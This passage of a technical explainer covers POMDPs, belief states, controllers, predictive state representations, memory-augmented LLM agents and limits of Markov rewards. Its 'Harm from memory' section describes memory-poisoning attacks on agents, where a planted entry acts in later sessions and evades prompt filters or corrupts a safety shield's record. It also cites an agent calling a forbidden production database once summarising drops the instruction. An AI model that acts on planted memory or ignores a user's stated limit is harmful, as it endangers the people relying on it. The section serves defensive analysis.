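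### Why the belief is enough

Suppose two agents in the same POMDP have different histories but the same belief. By the Markov property, history is irrelevant to the future once the current state is known. A history can therefore affect predictions only through the probabilities it gives the possible current states, and those are the same for both agents. If both take the same action and receive the same observation, their beliefs will match again, because the update uses only b, a and o. Neither agent can gain by recalling how it reached its belief. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

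A POMDP is therefore also an MDP whose states are beliefs. Its actions are the same as before. Its reward is the average of R under the belief:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

The belief MDP's transitions follow from the belief update. Taking action a in belief b produces observation o with probability Pr(o | a, b), and each observation leads to exactly one new belief. An optimal policy for the belief MDP, combined with a correct update, is optimal for the original POMDP.

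The reward ρ depends on the agent's belief about which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the agent still can't earn reward just by believing that it is in a good state, because it calculates its belief from a correct model, so the belief gives the true probabilities of the states. This argument fails if T or O is wrong, because the agent may then be confident of being in a state it is not in, and ρ no longer equals the reward it can expect.

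The belief MDP has infinitely many states, even if the POMDP has only two, so a planner can't list them all as it would for the visible machine. Over a finite number of steps, it can instead list the possible plans. A plan is a tree with an action at the root and a branch for each observation, leading to the next action. Its value is the average of its values from each hidden state, weighted by the agent's belief in that state, so on a graph of value against belief each plan is a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two states). The best achievable value is the upper edge of these lines. It tends to sag in the middle, where the agent is unsure of the state and can't fit its action to it, so the agent can sometimes do better overall by giving up some reward to learn more about the state.

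The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 trees for two steps, 32,768 for four and about 2 billion for five. Most of them are worse than some other tree at every belief, and practical algorithms depend on discarding these early.

### The machine with its wear hidden

In a variant of this example, the machine's owner can see when it is Broken but cannot tell Good from Worn. The reward doesn't help distinguish them, because a run earns 10 in either condition. The owner begins with a freshly serviced machine, which is certainly Good.

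Let b be the belief that the machine is Worn. After a run, the machine is Worn with probability 0.1(1 − b) + 0.8b and Broken with probability 0.2b. If it hasn't broken, the new belief is

b′ = (0.1 + 0.7b) / (1 − 0.2b)

The belief that the machine is Worn starts at 0 and rises to 10%, 17%, 23%, 27% and 31% over the first five runs. Servicing resets it to 0. Every surviving machine looks the same, so the belief depends only on the number of runs since the last service, and choosing a policy for the belief MDP means choosing k, the number of runs between services.

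| Runs before each service (k) | Belief in Worn at service | Chance of breaking before service | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 52.6 |
| 2 | 17% | 2.0% | 66.5 |
| 3 | 23% | 5.4% | 71.0 |
| 4 | 27% | 9.7% | 72.4 |
| 5 | 31% | 14.7% | 72.7 |
| 6 | 34% | 19.9% | 72.6 |

Beyond six runs the value keeps falling towards 69.5, the value of never servicing the machine. So k = 5 is optimal, and because the belief is a sufficient statistic, no other use of the history can do better. The owner should service the machine once the belief that it is Worn passes about 29%, and can do this with a counter that goes up to five, without calculating any probabilities.

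An owner without a counter has to treat every unbroken machine alike. Always running it gives 69.5. Servicing it at random, with about a 3% chance at each step, gives about 69.7, the most any memoryless rule can achieve. Memory therefore recovers only 3 of the 22 points between this owner and one who can see the wear. A perfect wear sensor could add at most the other 19.

An owner who remembered only the most likely state would never service the machine, and so would do no better than one who always runs it. The probability the owner assigns to Worn approaches 50% but never reaches it, so Good is always the more likely state. Kaelbling and colleagues reject this kind of memory because an agent has to take account of how uncertain it is.

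When the owner could see the machine's wear, the policy with the highest value never broke it. With the wear hidden, the optimal policy has a 39% chance of breaking the machine within 20 steps and is certain to break it eventually. The owner can rule out a breakdown only by servicing the machine after every run, which gives a value of 52.6.

### Controllers that never calculate a belief

The counter is a finite-state controller, a memory with a fixed number of settings called nodes. Each node specifies an action and, for every observation, the node to move to next. The machine's controller has six nodes, five that run the machine and one that services it.

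Such a controller is easy to analyse because the node and the hidden state together form an ordinary Markov chain, with 6 × 3 = 18 combinations for the machine. The analyst can compute both the controller's value and the 39% breakdown probability from this chain, but needs the transition probabilities, which the controller itself doesn't use.

A counter is enough here because all surviving machines have produced the same observations. If the owner could also hear a rattle that is more common in Worn machines, the right beliefs about two machines with equal run counts could differ, and the controller would have to respond to the rattles too.

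Kaelbling and colleagues use the tiger problem to show how controllers depend on the quality of observations. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It receives 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which correctly indicates the tiger's location with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and the problem starts again.

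Opening a door at random is worth −45 on average, so an agent with no information should listen. The optimal discounted policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, when it is 97% sure the tiger is there, and then open the opposite door. A controller with five nodes can carry out this policy, using three for listening and one for opening each door. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five and the controller needs eleven nodes, although the problem has the same number of states, actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that there is no known bound on the size of an optimal controller in terms of the size of the problem.

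Sometimes no finite controller is optimal, but the method in Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* finds one within any chosen ε > 0 of optimal after finitely many rounds. Each round calculates the values of all nodes by solving linear equations, looks one step ahead for better choices of action and successor node, and changes, merges or adds nodes accordingly. Whenever a round changes the controller, the new one is at least as good at every belief and better at some. On ten test problems, the method was between 10 and 120 times as fast as value iteration, and some of its controllers had several hundred nodes. The problems were small because the look-ahead step was impractical at the time for more than about fifteen states, actions or observations.

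### Predictions in place of hidden states

A belief assigns probabilities to states that may never be observed. If Worn is invisible, we can't use a maintenance log to check directly that a machine is Worn with probability 31%, but we can use it to check how often machines break on their sixth run since a service. Under the model, this should be about 6% of the time (0.2 × 31%). While the machine is working, this prediction carries the same information as the belief.

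A predictive state representation describes a system's state using predictions about future observations. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) defines a test as a sequence of actions paired with observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of predictions can serve as the state if it determines the prediction for every other test.

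"Predictive Representations of State" uses an example with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The agent observes a 1 if it resets when the system is already there, and a 0 otherwise. Right after a reset, the chance that another reset would produce a 1 is 1. It falls to 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four and 0.3125 after five or six, and gradually approaches 0.2. An agent that remembers only its last k actions and observations cannot track this chance exactly, because after k floats its memory contains only floats and zeros, and it cannot tell how many floats have passed since the last reset. An agent can track the chance exactly with a belief over the five positions. It can also do so with just two predictions, the chance of a 1 from resetting now and the chance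 of a 1 from floating once and then resetting, though updating these two takes a nonlinear rule.

If every prediction must be a weighted sum of the ones the agent stores, Littman and colleagues prove that it never needs more of them than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, show where the number comes from. They imagine an infinite table with a row for every possible history, a column for every test, and the predictions as entries. If the table has rank n, there are n columns, the core tests, from which weighted sums produce all the others. The agent stores its predictions for the core tests and updates each one by a ratio:

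Pr(test q | history, then a and o) = Pr(a, o and then q | history) / Pr(a, o | history)

The top and bottom are themselves predictions for tests, so the stored numbers determine both.

Because the weights may be negative, unlike the probabilities in a POMDP, predictive representations can describe more systems, including one of rank 3 that no POMDP with finitely many states can reproduce. A designer who starts from data rather than a model must still find the core tests and estimate their weights, which *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) treats as two separate problems. Littman and colleagues left rewards out of their formulation, so a designer has to add them to plan with it, for example as part of each observation.

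### How hard planning becomes

For an MDP with a visible state, a computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that POMDPs with a finite horizon are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. No polynomial-time method exists for them unless all of those problems have one, which most theorists doubt. Even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while it acts.

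Limiting the size of the policy makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best small policy in the class NP^PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't generally help. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for several kinds of POMDP, a fast algorithm that always comes within a constant factor of the optimum either cannot exist or can exist only if an equality such as P = NP or P = PSPACE holds. These are worst-case results, and a POMDP with as much structure as the hidden machine can be easy to solve.

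*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. This holds for discounted, undiscounted and average rewards. With discounting, a program can approximate the best value as closely as desired by ignoring the distant future. But if the best value equals the threshold, no approximation can settle whether it exceeds the threshold. For undiscounted rewards, even the approximation problem is undecidable.

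The proof also covers state avoidance, so no program can determine for every POMDP whether some policy keeps the chance of ever reaching a bad state below, say, 5%. Model checkers routinely determine this for finite MDPs, where the state is visible.

Demanding complete certainty makes the question decidable again, because exact probabilities no longer matter. Tracking the set of states the system could be in is enough, and a finite POMDP has only finitely many such sets. A shield can then use the current set to decide which actions to block, without knowing the exact state. After one run, the hidden machine could be Good or Worn. Running a Worn machine might break it, so the shield blocks a second run until the next service.

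## How is memory added to the model, and what does it change?

A modeller can add any memory by treating each pair (s, m), a world state and a memory content, as one larger state. For example, combining the machine's condition with the owner's run counter produces an ordinary Markov chain. Researchers now do the same for agents built on language models, whose memories may hold thousands of pieces of text. The theorems about finite MDPs still apply if the memory is finite, but many fail if it can grow without limit.

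### Pairing states with memory contents

The construction needs a read rule and a write rule. The read rule determines which part of m the policy receives. The write rule W gives the probability that the memory changes from m to m′ after a step. The transition probabilities for pairs are then

Pr((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = T(s, a, s′) × W(m′ | m, s, a, s′)

and the reward is still R(s, a). These products sum to 1 for each pair and action, because T sums to 1 over s′ and W over m′. The pairs also have the Markov property, since nothing on the right-hand side is older than the present pair.

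An owner who services the machine after every second run produces a sequence of conditions that is not a Markov chain. Letting m be the number of runs since the last service turns it into one:

| Pair | Action | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| (Good, 0) | run | (Good, 1) with 0.9, (Worn, 1) with 0.1 |
| (Good, 1) | run | (Good, 2) with 0.9, (Worn, 2) with 0.1 |
| (Worn, 1) | run | (Worn, 2) with 0.8, (Broken, 2) with 0.2 |
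| (Good, 2) | service | (Good, 0) |
| (Worn, 2) | service | (Good, 0) |

A Worn machine can break on the next step if m is 1 but not if m is 2. Each cycle of two runs and a service has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% chance of a breakdown, so the machine lasts 149 steps on average.

If S and the set of memory contents are both finite, and the write rule doesn't change over time, the pairs form a finite MDP. Some fixed rule from pairs to actions is then optimal, value iteration can find it, and a model checker can calculate the probability of a breakdown. But adding memory makes the problem larger. With the six-setting counter, the machine has 18 pairs instead of 3 states, which makes R-MAX's bound on mistakes 36 times as large.

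The optimal value of (s, m) is still V*(s), whatever the memory m contains. Memory can help only an agent that cannot see the whole state, does not know T and R, or cannot choose its actions freely. Agents built on language models often have all three limitations.

### When the memory keeps growing

Suppose the write rule adds a record of every step and never deletes one. *MemQ* (2026) points out that the current task and the memory together still form a Markov process, provided the language model's parameters are frozen. But there are infinitely many possible pairs of task and memory, and no pair can occur twice because the memory grows at every step.

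Value iteration and model checking no longer work in their usual form, because a computer cannot sweep through infinitely many pairs. Q-learning's convergence theorem doesn't apply, because it requires infinitely many repeat visits. PAC bounds that depend on the number of states become infinite. Regret bounds that use the diameter also fail, because the agent cannot return from a longer memory to a shorter one.

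The machine has six state-action pairs, so even a 20-step log has up to 6²⁰ possible contents, about 3.7 million billion. If the order of the entries doesn't matter, the log can be a table of counts, with at most 53,130 possible contents. The counts still grow forever. Capping them makes the memory finite again, but the agent then treats some different histories alike.

Even if memory makes the state space infinite, the Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. A shield computed from S, A and T also keeps working, because it blocks actions based only on the world state, not the learner's memory.

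### Memento's case bank

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, applied the growing-memory model to an agent that researches questions on the web. Its language models are frozen, and it adapts by storing past cases and reusing them. They call the model a Memory-Based MDP:

(S, A, P, R, γ, M)

P is the transition function, the usual T. M is the memory space, which contains every finite sequence of (state, action, reward) triples. States and actions are texts of any finite length, so S and A are infinite too. The memory at step t is the case bank Mₜ, and each step has five parts:

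1. Retrieve a case c from the bank with probability μ(c | s, Mₜ).
2. Give s and c to the language model, which produces action a with probability p(a | s, c).
3. Receive the reward r = R(s, a).
4. Add the triple (s, a, r) to the bank.
5. Move to the next state with probability P(s′ | s, a).

Since any case in the bank might be the one retrieved, the probability of an action is a sum over cases:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) p(a | s, c)

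Suppose the machine is Worn and its bank holds two cases, (Worn, run, 10) and (Worn, service, 0). The retrieval rule picks the first case with probability 0.7, and the language model chooses to service the machine with probability 0.1 after reading the first case and 0.6 after reading the second. The agent then services the machine with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. A better retrieval rule could raise this to at most 0.6, but the optimal policy requires 1. If the bank is empty, as it is when the published algorithm starts, the sum has no terms and the formula doesn't define a policy, so a working system needs a default prompt.

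Zhou and colleagues train only the retrieval rule μ. They treat the choice of a case as the action, so Q(s, M, c) is the value of retrieving case c. They also add a bonus, weighted by α, for varied retrieval. The best rule then retrieves each case with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). With α = 0.1, a case worth 0.9 is chosen over one worth 0.6 about 95% of the time. This rule is optimal for the reward plus the bonus, so it is not quite optimal for the reward R alone.

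*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a successor whose memory consists of reusable files of instructions and code. It writes out the MDP over pairs x = (s, M), again with the choice of case as the action. The language model's choice of a is part of the transition probabilities:

Pr(x′ | x, c) = Σₐ p(a | s, c) P(s′ | s, a), counting only actions whose write step produces the memory in x′

In this MDP, the language model is therefore part of the environment. The best retrieval rule depends on which language model is used, and an operator who switches to a newer model is working with a different MDP.

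### Which theorems carry over

*Memento 2* (Wang, 2025) proves that a form of policy iteration over the pairs converges to the optimal retrieval policy if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. But policy iteration evaluates a policy at every pair, while a running agent meets one pair per step and never returns to it. A proof in *MemRL* (2026) is closer to what an agent can do, because it concerns estimates of each memory's usefulness. These estimates converge if the distribution of tasks is fixed and the retrieval policy stabilises.

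| Result for finite MDPs | With a case bank that keeps growing |
|---|---|
| The Bellman equation has one bounded solution | Holds if rewards are bounded |
| Some fixed rule is optimal | Holds for retrieval, since each bank offers finitely many cases |
| Value iteration and model checking | Need someone to limit S, A and M first |
| Q-learning converges | Not covered, because no pair recurs |
| PAC and regret bounds | Infinite, so they guarantee nothing |
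| A shield built from T enforces safety | Holds, if someone can supply T |

The system Zhou and colleagues tested is simpler than their model. It stores only the last step of each task, and it retrieves several top-ranked cases instead of drawing one at random. It also treats planning as a one-step problem, so Q predicts only whether the task will succeed with a given case. This turns learning into ordinary classification and avoids the infinite set of pairs, but it leaves out how a stored case affects later tasks.

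One-step learning would fail on the machine because a learner that used only the immediate reward would never service it. Memento is less exposed to this problem because its reward already reflects the outcome of a whole task.

### Memory operations as actions

Memento writes to its bank automatically, but an agent can also decide what to store. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, the agent observes a set of memory bits along with the world, and its actions include changing those bits. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for this enlarged problem makes the whole agent optimal. *The act of remembering* (2020) traces the idea to the 1990s and reports that such memories outperformed LSTMs, a standard type of neural network with built-in memory, and trained faster.

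Giving an agent more freedom in how it uses memory can make learning harder. *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (2021) compares a memory that can move between any of its settings with one that always holds the last few actions and rewards. When training started from random policies, agents with the freer memory learned poorly, while agents with the fixed memory learned faster and performed better.

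In *AtomMem*, Huo, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to language models, using a POMDP whose state has an environment part and a memory part. At each step the agent acts on the environment and can also create, read, update or delete memory entries. It always sees one entry, a scratchpad, but must issue a read to see any of the others, so its own memory is partly hidden from it. The memory starts empty for each task. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar POMDP, in which a write with a small immediate penalty can be worthwhile because it improves later retrieval.

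*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Memory MDP" whose only actions are memory operations. A small controller decides whether to retrieve entries, insert a stored plan, merge or prune the store, or do nothing. The language model that performs the task is part of the environment. The controller's state is a key with eight fields, such as the type of goal, whether the agent is stuck and roughly how large the memory is.

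A short key solves the problem of pairs that never recur, but it gives up the Markov property. All stores with 50 or more entries look the same size to the controller, and the key doesn't record whether those entries are any good. Jiang and colleagues measured the trade-off by making the key coarser or finer on a stream of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator:

| Distinct keys visited | Tasks solved |
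|---|---|
| 68 | 63.4% |
| 312 | 67.9% |
| 1,140 | 65.7% |
| 3,420 | 61.2% |

A coarse key merges situations that call for different actions, while a fine key leaves too little experience of each situation. With 402 tasks, a fine key reached 69.4%, but there was no default-key run of that length for comparison.

The standard regret bound for the controller's learning method assumes that each action in each key has a fixed distribution of returns. Jiang and colleagues state that this bound does not cover their system. The store changes, rewards arrive only at the end of a task, and a pruning action receives no credit for helping with later tasks.

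### Published tuples that share letters

A reader cannot tell from the letters alone what a published tuple contains. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Makes Skillful*, reuse the Memory-Based MDP for medical agents but write the reward function as E. They also replace the append-only write step with a general update that can revise or remove entries. A survey by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, uses a tuple with a different purpose:

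| Source | Tuple | Transitions | Reward | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | (S, A, P, R, γ, M) | P | R | M |
| Sun and colleagues | (S, A, P, E, γ, M) | P | E | M |
| Huo and colleagues | (S, A, P, Ω, O, R, γ) | P | R | Part of S |
| Jiang and colleagues | (S, A, T, R, γ) | T | R | Summarised in S |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | (S, O, M, T, π) | None | None | M |

In the survey's tuple, T is the set of actions and tools. The environment's response to an action appears in the accompanying equations but not in the tuple. The tuple has no reward, so no policy can be called optimal or better than another. It includes the policy π, so, unlike an MDP, it describes a particular agent. This suits a survey of software designs, but theorems about MDPs can't be applied to it without adding transition probabilities and, for questions about value, a reward.

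The same survey later lists an agent's core components as (Φ, M, T, P), where P is "profiling", the agent's assigned role. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the operation R retrieves memories and E reorganises them. Hu and colleagues say that papers on "agent memory" differ drastically in their aims, assumptions and terms.

### Measured gains

Zhou and colleagues compared their agent with and without its case bank, using GPT-4.1 to plan and o4-mini to carry out the plans. A language model graded the answers:

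| Benchmark | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| Seven question-answering datasets | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 17.4% | 24.4% |

Cases from four of the seven datasets also raised scores on the other three by 4.7 to 9.6 points, so the agent was doing more than looking up earlier answers. Scores were highest when the agent retrieved four cases and slightly lower when it retrieved more, up to 32.

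Another of their experiments suggests a smaller effect. Over five rounds on the question-answering datasets, the agent with a trained retrieval rule improved from 80.5% to 85.4%. The agent without a case bank improved from 78.7% to 84.5%, so the bank's growth can't explain most of the first agent's improvement.

*Memento-Skills* reports gains of 13.7 points on GAIA and 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam over a version that could read and write memories but didn't improve its skills. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web search and other tools. During learning, a judge compared each answer with the correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use would seldom have.

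Learning to manage the memory also helped. Huo and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on long documents and web searches. It averaged 50.3% with the memory operations alone and 58.8% after reinforcement learning trained it to use them. An untrained agent with the full text in its prompt averaged 46.0%. In the household tasks, Jiang and colleagues' controller raised the success rate from 59.7% to 67.9%, averaged over five runs with different task orders. Its gain on GAIA, from 21.2% to 22.4%, could be due to chance.

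### Harm from memory

Adding memory can make an agent perform worse. Jiang and colleagues adapted nine earlier memory designs and compared each with an empty memory on six benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 4 in one software framework, six of the nine scored lower on average than the empty memory. The worst design averaged 23.8%, compared with 29.0% for the empty memory, and solved 5.2% of the household tasks, compared with 14.2%.

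The newer GPT-6 Luna did better with all nine designs on average in that framework, but none of them beat the empty memory on GAIA. The effect of memory also depended on the framework. A design called G-Memory cut correct GAIA answers from 49 to 31 out of 165 in one framework and raised them from 40 to 54 in another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

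Clutter in memory seems to be part of the problem. Over a stream of 400 tasks, an agent with a fixed retrieval routine solved 44% of the first hundred and 45% of the last hundred. An agent with the full controller, which could merge and prune entries, improved from 46% to 64%. Without merging and pruning it finished at 56%, so those two operations account for about 8 points of the full controller's final 19-point lead over the fixed routine. By then, the full controller's store held 176 general rules, and the fixed routine's held 412.

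The assumptions of the Memory-Based MDP allow bad retrieval. The theorem guarantees a good result only for the optimal retrieval rule, and an agent with a poor rule can do worse than one with nothing to retrieve. If the agent can choose to retrieve nothing, as in the Memory MDP, the optimal policy can't do worse than an agent with an empty memory. The agent may still do worse while it is learning.

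Wrong entries break the model's assumption that the reward stored with a case always equals R(s, a). If a judge marks a failed attempt as a success, the bank contains a triple that has probability 0 in the model. The agent may then retrieve the bad case, fail in the same way and store another one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) warns that a single bad write can affect many later steps because stored memories influence the decisions that determine what the agent stores next.

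A stale entry was correct when the agent wrote it but became misleading because the world changed, for example when a website moved a page. Such changes violate the assumption that P and R stay the same over time. Du notes that stale recall can be worse than no recall. Adding a date to each entry lets the agent discount old ones, but the agent can't tell from the date alone which entries have expired.

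Compression can also discard important information. In Du's example, an instruction never to call a company's production database directly disappears after several rounds of summarising, and the agent then calls the database. A model in which memory stands in for a hidden state, as a belief state does, fails here because it requires the memory to keep everything in the history that matters for future decisions, and a summary may not.

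In the model, memory m changes only through the write rule W. If someone else can edit the memory, for example by planting an entry, it has transitions that the model lacks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in one ordinary session, an attacker can plant an entry that takes effect much later. Filtering the current prompt doesn't remove the entry, because it is already in the store.

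The owner of the machine with hidden wear uses a counter to know when to service it, which is after every five runs. Suppose an attacker keeps resetting the counter to 0 before it reaches five. The owner never services the machine again, and the chance of a breakdown within 20 steps rises from 39% to 77%. The value falls only from 72.7 to 69.5, so someone monitoring average reward might not notice.

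Ding and colleagues observe that if an agent resets after each task, its designers can argue for its safety one task at a time, but that persistent memory invalidates this argument. A proof that starts from a pair with empty memory does not cover a task that starts from a pair with poisoned memory. Poisoned memory does not affect a shield that reads only the visible state of the world. But the shield for the hidden machine has to remember whether the machine has run since its last service, so an attacker who can edit that record can make the shield permit a run that breaks the machine.

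## Can a reward function say what the designer wants?

An optimal policy does what the designer wants only if R ranks behaviour as the designer would. For some goals, no reward on states and actions gives that ranking. For many others, a suitable reward exists, but the designer may write down the wrong one.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the designer always ranks the histories it tends to produce at least as high. Such a ranking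 corresponds to a reward function if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can rank any two gambles or call them equal | A safer machine and a cheaper one are simply not comparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Running beats waiting, waiting beats servicing, servicing beats running |
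| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order | Keep the chance of a breakdown at or below 10% |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Any chance of a breakdown, however small, outweighs any profit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of A and B only rescales the preference between them | Use a different test from last time |

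The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. They guarantee that every history h has a utility u(h), and that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The reward for a step could then be the increase in utility that the step produces. But that increase may depend on the whole history, whereas R in an MDP depends only on the present state and action, so these four axioms are not quite enough.

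The fifth axiom removes the dependence on the past. If the designer prefers continuation A to continuation B, then after a shared first step t the strength of that preference is multiplied by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every A and B. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0. Then

u(t, then h) − u(t) = γ(t) u(h)

If we write r(t) for u(t), this becomes u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), the recursive formula for a discounted return. The discount can vary from step to step, so the theorem covers more goals than an MDP with one fixed γ.

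Psychologists have found that people's choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's model in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Their theorem still doesn't cover designers whose goals are themselves inconsistent.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the same problem in a fixed, finite environment. They consider three kinds of task:

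- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is not
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories of a given length, for example one that favours reaching a goal within thirty steps or a nearer subgoal within twenty

For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no suitable reward on states and actions. Their main example has two states and two actions. Imagine an inspector who visits two plants in turn, starting with plant 1, and runs test X or test Y at each. The designer wants the plants to get different tests and doesn't care which plant gets which. The state is the plant and the action is the test, so there are four deterministic policies (XX, XY, YX and YY), of which only XY and YX are acceptable.

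With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 5.26 for plant 1 and 4.74 for plant 2. The value of XY is therefore 5.26 R(1, X) + 4.74 R(2, Y), and the other values have the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

V(XY) + V(YX) = V(XX) + V(YY)

because each side contains all four rewards with the same weights. Whatever the rewards are, XY and YX cannot both be worth more than XX and YY. If both acceptable policies are optimal, so are the other two. The task breaks the fifth axiom, because the test at plant 1 reverses the designer's preference at plant 2 instead of rescaling it.

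A similar problem arises when a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states. In nearly all settings, there were some sets that no reward could express, and the share that a reward could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

A designer who knows T can check for this problem in advance. Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Knowing T matters because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward works in both.

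Whether a reward can express a task also depends on what counts as expressing it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if a task is just one deterministic policy, some reward always makes it optimal, for example a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly. In a complex environment a learner seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others affects what it ends up doing.

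### Putting the past into the state

The inspector's task is easy to express as a reward if the state also records the last test. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for choosing a different test from last time and 0 for repeating it. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer's states hold more information than the transitions require. The agent must also see or remember the added information, or its problem becomes a POMDP.

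A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a systematic way to keep such records. It is a finite-state machine with a node for each stage of a task. Events in the environment move it from node to node, and the reward depends on both the node and the event. Pairing each world state with a node gives a larger MDP, just as pairing states with memory contents does. But the node records task progress so that the designer can calculate the reward, while an agent's memory M is meant to help it choose actions.

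Suppose the designer of the wearing machine's reward wants to discourage needless services, and decides to deduct 20 for a second service within any ten steps. R(s, a) cannot express this, because a Worn machine looks the same whether its last service was two steps ago or fifty. A reward machine needs ten nodes, numbered 0 to 9, which count the steps until the next service is free of the penalty:

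| Node | Action | Next node | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | run | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | service | 9 | 0 |
| u, from 1 to 9 | run | u − 1 | 0 |
| u, from 1 to 9 | service | 9 | −20 |

Three conditions and ten nodes make 30 pairs, so this is still a finite MDP. Its optimal policy runs a Good machine, as before. It services a Worn machine at node 0 and at node 3 or above, but at node 1 or 2 it runs the machine until the penalty lapses.

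### Limits that a richer state may not remove

Some designers have several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking is equivalent to one based on a weighted sum of them. So, except in degenerate cases, a single reward cannot put safety strictly first and use profit only to break ties. It also cannot express the goal of maximising whichever objective is doing worst, or of maximising profit subject to a limit on something else.

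Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this last kind can break the independence axiom. Suppose the owner wants as much profit as possible with at most a 10% chance of a breakdown. Plan A earns 50 and never breaks the machine. Plan B earns 80 but has a 20% chance of breaking it, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether to carry out the plan or leave the machine idle and earn nothing. The expected profit is then 25 with A and 40 with B, and B's chance of a breakdown falls to 10%, which is within the limit, so B is better. Recording more of the past cannot fix this, because the ranking depends on the probabilities of whole histories, and no single history contains those probabilities.

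A designer can express more with several rewards, each with its own limit, than with a single reward. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) solves the two-state problem this way without adding memory. In the inspector's case, the designer gives 1 point for each use of test Y and accepts a policy if its discounted total lies between 2 and 8. XX scores 0 and YY scores 10, so both fail, while XY and YX pass with 4.7 and 5.3. Miura proves that the method can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical discounted visits.

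Risk aversion is hard to express for a different reason. The right choice can depend on how much reward the agent has already received. Suppose the designer cares about the square root of the total reward, so that each extra unit matters less. Starting from 0, a certain 5 is better than a 50% chance of 11, since √5 = 2.24 and half of √11 is 1.66. Starting from 100, the gamble is slightly better, 10.27 against 10.25. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So, except in trivial cases, no reward function on the original states has a return equal to the square root of another's. A richer state does help here. If it records the total so far (and the time, if there is discounting), the designer can set each reward to the increase in the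 square root of that total. But there may be infinitely many possible totals, and planning methods for finite MDPs then don't apply directly.

Skalse and Abate call a third class of tasks modal, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction. For the machine, the designer could penalise entering Broken, the only condition with no way back to Good. But if a mechanic can repair Broken machines, that penalty no longer matches the instruction. Skalse and Abate prove that if an instruction really depends on the transition function T, no single reward is right for every T. Recording the past doesn't help, because the past doesn't determine what is possible. The designer has to work out in advance which states allow a return, but people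 often use reinforcement learning because they don't know T.

### When the designer writes the wrong reward

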